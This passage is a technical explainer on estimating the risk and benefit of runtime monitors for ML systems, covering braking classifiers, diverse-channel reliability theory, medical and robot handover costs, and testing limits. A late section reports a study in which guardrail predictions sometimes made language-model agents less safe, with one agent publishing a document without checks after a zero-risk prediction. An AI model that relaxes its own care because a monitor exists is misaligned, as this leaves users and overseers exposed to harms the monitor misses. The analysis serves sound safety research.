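The straight line also means that a detector can lower a classifier's calculated risk only if braking at every image would lower it at least as much. With severities of 3 and 1, the risk of braking at every image is the share of images without a hazard. Suppose both components always met their deadlines and the detector brought the risk down to the reported 0.2104. Then braking at every image would have had a risk no higher than 0.2104, so at least 79% of the images must have contained a hazard. Missed deadlines complicate this conclusion because a flag can also make up for a late classifier, although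 a timer could trigger the brakes then without examining the image.

### When rain causes both errors and flags

All these results concern the calculated risk. The real detector may have been much more useful, because A8 leaves out the benefit of flagging the conditions in which the classifier is weak. Suppose it rains in 5% of images, hazards are equally common in both kinds of weather, and the false alarm rate is always 1%. The other rates are:

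| Weather | Share of images | Hazards missed by the classifier | Images flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 3% | 1% |
| Rain | 5% | 43% | 90% |

Overall, the classifier still misses 5% of hazards, and the detector flags 5.45% of images. Flags and misses are independent within each kind of weather but correlated overall, because 43% of the misses happen in the rain, where the detector flags almost everything. The detector therefore catches 39% of the misses, about seven times its overall flag rate.

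The true risk is 0.367, which is 28% lower than without a detector. An analyst who assumed (7) would use 5.45% for both c and d and get 0.536, which is 5% higher than without a detector. The analyst would wrongly reject the detector because the assumption removes the difference between c and d that makes it useful.

The example also shows why separate training doesn't make failures independent. Even if the two networks had different designs and training data and shared no code, they would still receive the same image, taken in the same weather. In the experiment, Yuhas and Easwaran also trained both networks on images from the same 20 video clips, so any street scene missing from those clips is new to both.

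### Difficulty and covariance

Software engineers faced the same question decades earlier. In the nuclear and aviation industries, designers sometimes have separate teams write different versions of a safety program, so that one version can work when another fails. If two versions each fail on one demand in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million.

Experiments and theory showed that this calculation is too optimistic. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that the assumption of independent failures is untenable. In their model, each version of a program has a failure set, which is the subset of all possible demands that it can't handle. Two versions fail together on the demands in both failure sets. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, called the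 evidence against independence "overwhelming".

Eckhardt and Lee explained the problem in 1985 through the difficulty of each demand. *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, by Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, defines difficulty as the probability that a program fails on a given input, when the program is chosen at random from all those a development process might have produced. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions from different processes in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989).

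Let θA(x) be the difficulty of demand x for process A, and θB(x) its difficulty for process B. If the two teams work independently, the probability that both programs fail on this particular demand is θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where pA and pB are the overall failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if demands that are difficult for one process tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it.

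A positive covariance can be far larger than the product of the two failure probabilities. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and two programs each fail independently on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent across all demands.

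The theory assumes independent development and still predicts dependent failures. Separate training is equivalent to independent development, so it doesn't justify A8. The comparison is quite close, because each training run produces a different network, much as each team would write a different program. An engineer could estimate the difficulty of an image by training 20 copies of the classifier and counting how many miss the hazard.

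For braking, pA is the probability that the classifier misses a hazard, and pB is the probability that the monitor leaves a hazard unflagged. In the rain example, their product is 0.05 × 0.9455 = 0.047, but the probability that both happen is 0.030. The covariance is −0.017, because the monitor flags hazards more often in the conditions where the classifier misses more of them. In the earlier example, where the monitor flagged 60% of hazards but only 20% of misses, the product is 0.02, the probability that both happen is 0.04, and the covariance is +0.02.

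An out-of-distribution detector is useful to the extent that it makes this covariance negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that a pair with negative covariance is more reliable than an independent pair. It adds that even when the covariance is positive, the worst case is Eckhardt and Lee's result for versions from a single process. Using different methods for the two versions therefore helps, though nobody can say in advance by how much.

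The covariance also depends on how much difficulty varies. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives an upper limit on the failure probability of a system with one software channel and one hardware channel. The limit is calculated from the software's overall failure probability and the variation in difficulty for the hardware, which engineers are more likely to know. If every demand were equally difficult for the hardware, the covariance would be zero, whatever the software's weak points. Radar doesn't need light, so difficulty varies less between day and night for a radar monitor than for one that uses the same camera as the classifier.

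### A channel that might be perfect

The covariance is very hard to measure for two complex programs that rarely fail. Littlewood and Rushby avoid measuring it by asking a different question about one of the channels. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in the UK, where either of two channels could shut down the reactor. The main channel had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults, and assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The backup channel was hard-wired and much simpler.

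An assessor can ask how likely a channel as simple as the backup is to contain any fault that could ever cause a failure. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel without such faults "perfect", and one that might have none "possibly perfect". Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect.

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Suppose, as a worst case, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect). Whether B is imperfect is settled before any demand arrives and doesn't change from one demand to the next. Once pA is known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand. So the two probabilities can simply be multiplied:

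P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain this independence with two urns. One urn holds a ball for every possible demand, and the ball is black if A fails on that demand. The other holds a ball for every program that B's developers might have written, and the ball is black if the program has a fault. Drawing a program from one urn does not affect which demand is drawn from the other.

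In practice, assessors don't know pA and pB, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If they see A fail during testing, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the system had to do, which would also make them doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with an extra term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + pA × pB

In the example, C is 10⁻⁵, pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², so C + pA × pB is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ would shrink their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. Assessors are reluctant to use a lower value for C, and UK guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit for claims about common-cause faults.

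A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo, which Littlewood and Rushby also describe, adds the assessor's doubts about pA and pB, so the beliefs about them don't need to be independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ has doubts of 5% and 10%, and so can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

### The risk of a monitored system

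Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to systems in which one channel does the work and a simpler one raises an alarm when it detects a problem. Equation (26) in their paper gives an upper limit on the risk per unit of time. With the severities written as S0 for an undetected failure and S1 for a needless alarm, it is

R ≤ S0 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + S1 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2)

| Term | Meaning | What Littlewood and Rushby suggest |
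|---|---|---|
| M1 | Rate of undetected failures caused by parts that both channels share | Much smaller than FA |
| FA | Rate of other failures of the working channel | No figure |
| PB1 | Probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures | 10⁻³ is enough for a large benefit |
| M2 | Rate of needless alarms caused by shared parts | Small |
| FB2 | Rate of needless alarms from the monitor if it is imperfect in this respect | About 10⁻³, from testing |
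| PB2 | Probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect | 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻³ with the tested value of FB2 |

Suppose the working channel fails once in 10,000 hours (FA = 10⁻⁴) and shared parts cause an undetected failure once in 10 million hours (M1 = 10⁻⁷). If the probability that the monitor is imperfect (PB1) is 10⁻³, the upper limit on undetected failures is 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, about 500 times lower than without the monitor. Making the monitor a thousand times less likely to be imperfect would only halve this limit, because the failures caused by shared parts would remain.

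Needless alarms require stronger evidence because they are a new risk that the monitor introduces. If their consequences are severe, Littlewood and Rushby ask for a PB2 of around 10⁻⁶. This requirement can be relaxed if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a needless alarm, or if the response to an alarm is milder. For the fuel system of the Airbus A340, an alarm would probably lead the pilots to follow a standard troubleshooting procedure, so a modest PB2 would be enough.

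The equation has the same structure as the braking formula. The failure rate FA corresponds to the classifier's misses, h × m, and PB1 corresponds to 1 − c. The classifier's false alarms have no counterpart because only the monitor can raise an alarm in this arrangement.

### Shared causes of failure

M1 and M2 cover failures that no improvement to the monitor's logic can prevent. The most obvious part that a classifier and its monitor can share is a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby mention an A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, which resulted from a poor method of removing spikes from measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow. The flight control computers used diverse software, but this step had no diverse backup.

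In the braking system of Yuhas and Easwaran, one camera supplies both the classifier and the detector. Heavy rain makes the classifier worse, but it also makes the image look unfamiliar, so the detector can flag it. But both networks can miss a hazard, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes beyond the headlights, that leaves no trace in an ordinary-looking image. Suppose 1% of hazards are invisible to the camera. If neither network reacts to them, they add 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.1 to the risk, which is half of the 0.2 that missed hazards contribute in the running example. A better monitor using the same camera could reduce only the other half.

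Channels can also fail together because their designs rest on the same mistaken assumption. In the A340 that lost two engines for lack of fuel, the designers had misjudged how to decide which of two control computers was healthier. This mistake affected both the control computers and the rule for ignoring the separate low-fuel alarm. Littlewood and Rushby call this essentially a common-cause failure. They suggest that a monitor should check something more directly related to safety, such as whether the fuel is properly distributed among the tanks. That check could have raised the alarm early in the flight and probably would have produced few false alarms.

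Labels pose a similar risk for a learned classifier and its monitor. If the people who label the training images don't count a person on a scooter as a pedestrian, a classifier and a monitor that both learn from those labels will treat the scooter rider as harmless. Testing against the same labels won't reveal the mistake. An out-of-distribution detector that never uses the labels won't learn this mistake from them, but if scooters are common in the training images, it will treat them as familiar and not flag them.

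### Why a learned monitor does not qualify

Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure of the possibly perfect channel in final testing disproves the claim that it is perfect, and that engineers must then replace the whole channel. The monitor in the running example leaves 40% of misses unflagged and flags 2% of correct 0s. It is therefore certainly imperfect in both respects, so PB1 and PB2 are both 1.

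With those values, equation (26) counts all the monitor's needless alarms but doesn't lower the risk for the failures it detects. By the same reasoning, c is 0 in the braking formula, which gives a risk of 0.5295. This is also the worst case that separate tests couldn't rule out. The limit remains valid, but it can't justify adding the monitor.

A learned monitor that had passed every test so far would still lack the other evidence Littlewood and Rushby rely on. They expect the monitor to be very simple, with a formal specification and ideally a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. Engineers can also generate a monitor automatically from a formal requirement. Neither method works for "flag every image on which the classifier is wrong", because anyone who could write that rule as a formal specification could use it to correct the classifier.

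Engineers could instead write a simple monitor for a property they can specify, such as a range for image brightness. Even if the monitor checks the range perfectly, brightness may not be a good sign of classifier errors. The simple detector that Dario and colleagues tested used properties of this kind and flagged only about a fifth of the images the network got wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby draw the same distinction. The match between a monitored property and the event that matters varies from one demand to the next, so they measure it as reliability, not perfection. On Flight 903, the monitor met its requirements exactly, but the requirements were wrong. If a property only sometimes indicates an error, the analyst again needs the probability that the property holds when the classifier fails, which is the catch rate with the covariance included.

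### Later criticism

Under the worst-case assumption, an imperfect channel B fails whenever channel A does. Popov concluded that B must then be either perfect or no more reliable than A. He considers the assumption hard to justify because it rules out a B that is imperfect but more reliable than A, such as a simple, carefully built channel with one rare fault.

The assumption causes a problem when assessors use test results to update their beliefs. Suppose A fails in a test and B handles the same demand correctly. Under the assumption, an imperfect B would have failed too, so the assessors must conclude that B is perfect and that the system can never fail. Popov found that the conservative assumptions remain conservative after an update when neither channel fails in testing, but may lead to optimistic predictions when one does. The error comes from treating the inequality's worst case as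 a description of how B behaves. The inequality still holds as an upper limit.

Zhao and colleagues address a different weakness: testing may provide almost no evidence that a program is perfect. A long record without failures could mean that the program is perfect or that it fails extremely rarely. If assessors specify only a few of their initial beliefs and assume the worst case for the rest, even an endless series of successful tests may not raise their confidence that the program is perfect.

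Their solution is to replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means a failure probability below some very small number ε. With pB now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel. For a reactor protection channel that faces about 100 demands in its lifetime, Zhao and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴, which gives a 99% chance that the channel never fails.

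This makes the claim easier to support with tests, but it doesn't make a learned braking monitor feasible. The monitor has to avoid needless flags on 14,400 images an hour, or 4.3 million a year in a car driven for 300 hours. To have a 99% chance of going a year without a needless flag, it would need a false flag rate of about two in a billion, assuming flags were independent from image to image. The monitor in the running example has a false flag rate of one in 50.

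## Monitors that hand the decision over

In the braking system, a flag has the same effect as a detection: the car stops. Many other systems respond to a flag by passing the decision on. A clinic asks a doctor to look at the scan, a landing system gives control back to the pilots, or a robot abandons its attempt and starts again. Assumptions A2 and A3 then fail, and the risk needs a term for a third outcome besides a right and a wrong decision:

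R = P(wrong and not flagged) × severity of a wrong decision + P(flagged) × average cost of handing over

The downsides of handing a decision over include delay, extra work and mistakes by whoever takes over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) presents a framework for robots in which designers should state, for each monitored condition, the required response, its deadline and who is responsible for resolving the condition. It also lists alert overload as one way monitors fail.

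### An event tree with a cost at each end

Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forwards, from an event to its possible consequences. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use an event tree with three levels:

1. Does the input come from a different distribution than the training data (a shift)?
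2. Does the out-of-distribution detector flag it?
3. Is the network's prediction right?

The tree has eight end points, or leaves. The probability of each leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the expected cost is the sum of each leaf's probability times its cost. As in the braking formula, the probabilities are conditional, so the events need not be independent.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues applied the tree to a network that outlines polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, in images from inside the colon. The cost per patient depends on the flag and the prediction but not on the shift, so the eight leaves share four costs:

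| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | $635 | $6,735 |
| Flag, so a doctor decides | $1,955 | $1,905 |

The examination costs $635, and a missed polyp adds a lifetime cost of $6,100. The cost of a flag includes $1,320 for the chance that the doctor misses the polyp too. If that amount covers nothing else, it implies that doctors miss about 22% of polyps ($1,320 / $6,100). The $50 discount for a wrong prediction reflects the value of a difficult image for retraining. The costs draw on US health economics, but Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues intend them "primarily as an illustrative example".

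The next table follows 1,000 patients through the tree. The network is right on 90% of familiar images and 60% of shifted ones, close to the accuracies in the study. The other rates are invented: 40% of images are shifted, and the detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the familiar ones.

| Images | Flag | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (600) | No | 486 | 54 |
| Familiar (600) | Yes | 54 | 6 |
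| Shifted (400) | No | 24 | 16 |
| Shifted (400) | Yes | 216 | 144 |

The average cost is $1,609 per patient, compared with $1,977 without the detector. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest a tolerable limit of $1,925, the cost of having a doctor check every patient, because above that limit a clinic might as well not use the network. In their study, the system without a detector exceeded this limit when about 40% of images were shifted, and the system with one exceeded it at about 90%. The invented rates give similar figures, 37% and 83%. A clinic could estimate its current shift rate from the detector's flags and stop using the network when the rate gets too high.

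When no images are shifted, the detector in the example raises the cost from $1,245 to $1,316, because the network misses only 10% of polyps in familiar images and the doctor who replaces it does worse. With these costs, handing over lowers the cost only if the network is wrong on more than about 21% of flagged images. In the example it is wrong on 150 of 420, or 36%. The other 270 handovers are needless because the network would have been right, and 216 of them are images that the detector correctly flagged as shifted.

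A single branch for "shifted" also combines very different conditions. The network classified 74%, 71% and 33% of images correctly in three unfamiliar collections. Without a detector, the system would reach the limit at a shift rate of about 70% if every shifted image were like those in the easiest collection, but at about 20% if they were all like those in the hardest. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found that their method substantially underestimated the cost for the system without a detector at high shift rates. They propose replacing the right-or-wrong branch with several levels of accuracy.

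They also varied the accuracy of each component and found that improving the detector reduced the risk more than an equal improvement in the classifier. They conclude that the detector is the better use of development resources, but the answer depends on the starting point and on where the classifier improves:

| Improvement of one percentage point | Saving per patient in the example |
|---|---|
| Detector, on all images | $8.79 |
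| Network, on all images | $35.17 |
| Network, on shifted images only | $2.26 |

Improving the network on all images saves the most because it still decides 58% of cases without a doctor. Improving it only on shifted images saves little because the detector already sends 90% of those to the doctor. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues note that a better network may make it easier to tell familiar images from shifted ones, so improving the network may also improve the detector.

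### When the response costs more than the failure

Handing over can also mean abandoning an attempt and trying again. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this response in simulated robot arms whose neural networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. When a monitor raised a flag, the robot stopped, reset the scene and started again. An attempt that had not succeeded after 220 steps counted as a failure. Losses were measured in resets, with a typical successful attempt counting as a tenth of a reset.

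One monitor raised a flag when the arm had barely moved for some time. In one of the main tests, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor flagged 87.9% of those, at step 133 on average. Stopping then saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to reset and repeat an attempt that would have succeeded. The break-even false alarm rate is

(0.137 / 0.863) × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 0.01

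The first factor is the number of failed attempts per successful one. The monitor's false alarm rate was 7.25%, so acting on its flags raised the average from 0.30 to 0.38 resets per completed task. Even a detector that recognized every failure at step zero would have raised the average if its false alarm rate had exceeded about 3%.

Standard measures of accuracy and timing would not have revealed this. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five such measures to several monitors and test sets, and the results favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 cases. Yet stopping and resetting did not clearly cost less than ignoring the monitor in any of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set. Accuracy scores can also mislead when they combine results from many tasks. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor can score well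 by recognizing hard tasks, even if it can't tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

In a milder response to the same alarms, the robot paused, released any object it was holding, drew back and carried on instead of resetting. This reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still gave no clear benefit over ignoring the monitors in the main tests.

These failures were unusually harmless because they were all timeouts, which only wasted time. Stopping early would be much more useful if the robot could injure someone. A monitor is also more useful when failures are common. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened a controller so that it failed in about a third of attempts, one monitor did reduce the cost slightly.

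### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Both the event tree and the robot study put every outcome on one scale of cost. Guerin and colleagues keep safety and performance apart. They give each moment after a prediction a safety score and a mission score, which measures progress with the task, and add up each kind of score over the rest of the run. Three averages then describe the monitor:

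| Figure | Definition | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Safety score with the monitor, minus the score without it | 0.0003 |
| Residual hazard | Safety score with perfect predictions, minus the score with the monitor | 0.0002 |
| Availability cost | Mission score without the monitor, minus the score with it | 0.0196 |

The running example uses a simple version in which each missed hazard costs one safety point and each unneeded action costs one mission point. In 10,000 images, the monitor prevents three misses, leaves two and causes 196 unneeded stops. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without the monitor, here 0.0005. Adding severities turns the separate figures back into the single risk, 0.2295 in the example:

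R = S0 × residual hazard + S1 × (availability cost + the classifier's own false alarms)

The results depend heavily on how points are awarded. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. In 53 runs, they disturbed the camera image with effects such as smoke and sun glare. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

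| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions and needless flags, per image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut driving time by 80% because a single flag ended the run. If results are counted per image instead, the monitor seems to remove three-quarters of the hazard with little downside.

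A needless flag can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for emergency drone landings in cities. The monitor rejects landing areas that look unsafe, and if it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when they counted only the unsafe areas it rejected. When they scored the place where the drone would land, the gain was 0.108, and it was sometimes negative because the monitor had rejected good options.

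### The runway monitors

Dario and colleagues used the per-image version to test monitors for their runway detector. Safety gain is the share of images on which the monitor rejects a wrong prediction, residual hazard is the share on which it accepts one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one. The last column is availability cost divided by safety gain.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Needless rejections per error caught |
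|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | |
| Operating-domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 3.5 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 3.7 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 1.7 |
| Operating-domain and out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 2.7 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 3.2 |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. However, the errors they catch overlap about as much as they would by chance. Each monitor catches 20–23% of the errors by itself. Together they catch 48%, and they would catch 51% if they caught errors independently.

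Adding the out-of-distribution detector to the other two monitors raises the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108. The combined monitor therefore rejects almost five more correct predictions for each additional error it catches, so the detector is worth adding only if accepting an error is at least five times as bad as rejecting a correct prediction.

Some of the availability lost to the operating-domain monitor may be unavoidable. The test set includes images taken outside the permitted range of positions and angles, where the system is not supposed to operate. The monitor is meant to reject these images, but each rejection counts as lost availability if the network's prediction is correct.

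Tests on distorted images show that safety gain or residual hazard alone can be misleading. With moderate blur, the network was wrong on 42.1% of images. The out-of-distribution detector reduced the residual hazard to zero, but only by rejecting every image, including the 57.9% that the network got right. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor caught less than 6% of those errors. This monitor relies on the network's internal values, which the noise also distorts.

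Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Their figures also don't include the risk that follows a rejection, when the pilots may have to take over close to the ground or abort the landing.

### What one figure and three figures hide

A single risk figure can make two very different systems look equal. Suppose a more sensitive braking monitor catches 80% of misses instead of 60%, but also flags 12.2% of correct 0s instead of 2%:

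| | Risk | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the running example | 0.2295 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| More sensitive monitor | 0.2295 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.12 |

The risk is the same, but the car with the more sensitive monitor brakes needlessly on about 13% of images, and few people would want to drive it. The separate figures show this. Readers who disagree with the severities can also apply their own to these figures.

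However, separate figures don't determine which monitor is better, so a developer can emphasize whichever figure looks better. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tests monitors for a network that detects cars, including its own monitor, which uses learned rules about conditions such as weather and lighting. The paper concludes that this monitor can reduce hazards without the high availability cost of the others, but its measured safety gain on hazardous misses was zero. A monitor that never raised a flag would have had the same safety gain and no availability cost.

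The last two columns show the safety gain multiplied by the severity ratio, minus the availability cost, so a positive number means the monitor is worth having.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Net benefit if a miss is 1,000 times as bad | Net benefit if it is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.769 | 4.03 | −0.29 |
| Random flags | 0.0015 | 0.431 | 1.09 | −0.28 |
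| Learned rules | 0 | 0.032 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| No flags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a ratio of 1,000, the neural network is best, although it needlessly flags 77% of images. At a ratio of 100, having no monitor is best. The learned rules are never best. The comparison is rough because safety gain and residual hazard should add to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the published totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

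The most informative report would give the separate figures, the severities, and the resulting risk, and would describe what happens after a flag.

### Whether better warnings reduce harm

So far, the monitor's flag has led to a fixed response. But a person or an AI agent may ignore a warning, misunderstand it or respond badly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using language model agents on multi-step tasks. A second model predicted the consequences of a proposed action and whether it would break a safety rule. The agent worked without these predictions, with predictions it could request and ignore, or with a gate that blocked actions predicted to be unsafe and told the agent to revise them.

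The table shows scores out of 100 for office-type tasks on a computer. The first number is for following the safety rules and the second is for completing the task.

| Agent | No predictions | Optional predictions | Enforced gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
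| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Optional predictions made two agents safer and two less safe. The agents requested them in 25–47% of runs and changed their next action afterwards in 88–95% of cases, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was at most 20%. The gate improved the safety scores of all four agents, but two completed noticeably less of their tasks. In simulated household tasks, only one agent had a larger share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe with the gate, rising from 20% to 33%. The gate also made the models process about six times as much text in the office tasks and three times as much in the household ones.

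Zhao and colleagues then changed the quality of the warnings behind the gate, using Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks:

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

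Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text left the gate's risk judgement unchanged, so it could still block actions. The agent still followed the rules but had less guidance on how to finish the task. Reversing the predictions gave the highest safety score, probably because the gate blocked so many harmless actions that the agent did little that could break a rule. Similarly, the runway monitor removed all hazard by rejecting every image.

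The last row is the most direct test of whether better warnings reduce harm. Feedback based on what the action did should be more accurate than a prediction, but it didn't improve the safety score. One reason is that the feedback covers only the next action, and the agent can still break a rule later. This result comes from one agent in one environment, and it shows only that greater accuracy may not help if the agent doesn't use the information well.

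Interventions can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. According to *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), intervening consistently made agents worse when they already had a high success rate, and helped modestly when they often failed. Even with ideal warnings, the gains were only about one to three percentage points. If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, warnings that rescue three in ten of the failing runs but spoil one in 30 of the successful ones have no net benefit. The paper recommends measuring both effects in a small trial before using such a system.

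The absence of a warning can do harm too. In one run recorded by Zhao and colleagues, an agent about to publish a document treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without further checks. In other runs, agents without any predictions identified risks themselves. The braking formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the classifier's miss rate is the same with or without a monitor. That is true of a fixed neural network, but an agent or a person may become less careful when they know something is checking their work. In the running example, the monitor's whole benefit would disappear if its presence raised the miss rate from 5% to 12%.

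## Estimating the failure probabilities

Yuhas and Easwaran note that engineers can estimate the terms of the risk formula by testing a particular pair of networks. The estimates apply only to that pair, because training involves chance and retraining either network changes its errors.

Each rate is a count divided by the number of images that could have contributed to it. The table shows these counts for the running example, in a test with 10,000 images. It also gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. The last column shows the risk with the true rate at each end of its interval and the other rates at their estimates.

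| Rate | Count | 95% confidence interval | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate, h | 100 of 10,000 | 0.8–1.2% | 0.19–0.27 |
| Miss rate, m | 5 of 100 | 1.6–11.3% | 0.10–0.48 |
| False alarm rate, a | 99 of 9,900 | 0.8–1.2% | 0.228–0.232 |
| Catch rate, c | 3 of 5 | 15–95% | 0.06–0.46 |
| False flag rate, d | 196 of 9,801 | 1.7–2.3% | 0.227–0.232 |

By a standard approximation, the catch rate c accounts for about 60% of the variance in the estimated probability of a missed hazard, the miss rate m for 38% and h for 2%. The false alarm and false flag rates add little uncertainty because they are estimated from thousands of images, and false alarms and false flags have a severity of only 1.

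Only the classifier's misses count towards the catch rate. Collecting 100 misses would take about 2,000 images with hazards, or 200,000 images from ordinary driving. If a better classifier missed only 0.5% of hazards, collecting 100 would take about two million images from ordinary driving.

### When a test finds no failures

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure probability is zero. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

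p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The failure probability is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If the braking classifier detected all 100 hazards in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, an engineer would need about 3,000 hazards without a miss, and finding that many would take about 300,000 images of ordinary driving.

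For the catch rate, a failure is a miss that the monitor doesn't flag. Suppose the monitor flagged all five misses in the test. The exact formula, which is needed with so few cases, gives an upper limit of 45% for the share of misses left unflagged. Even a perfect result would show only that c is at least 0.55, below the 0.6 in the running example. Showing that c is at least 0.99 would take about 300 misses, all flagged. At a miss rate of 5%, finding that many misses would require 6,000 hazards, or 600,000 images of ordinary driving.

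An engineer can also skip estimating c and count the hazards that the whole system misses. If it misses none in 10,000 images, the probability of a missed hazard is below 0.0003. At a severity of 1,000, the risk from missed hazards alone could still be as high as 0.3, so even a test of this size with no errors couldn't confirm the example's risk of 0.2295.

These limits become severe for systems that must almost never fail. In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby estimates that random testing can just about establish a failure probability of one in 1,000, or perhaps one in 10,000. He cites Butler and Finelli's calculation that establishing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take 114,000 years (a billion hours) of testing. For 95% confidence, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. Rushby also notes that the Airbus A320 family has flown about 100 million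 hours without a catastrophic software failure. By the 3/n rule, this record supports a rate below 30 failures per billion hours.

### Test sets with many hazards

Because hazards are rare, engineers often add more of them to a test set. This gives better estimates of m and c, but engineers can no longer estimate h from the share of hazards in the test set. The table compares ordinary driving with a test set in which half the images contain a hazard. The classifier and monitor have the same error rates in both.

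| In 10,000 images | Ordinary driving | Half the images contain a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 2 | 100 |
| Unneeded actions | 295 | 149 |
| Calculated risk | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| Unneeded actions caused by the monitor per missed hazard prevented | 65 | 0.66 |

Counting failures directly in the second test set would overstate the risk more than fortyfold. It would also make the monitor seem worth having even if a missed hazard were no worse than an unneeded stop.

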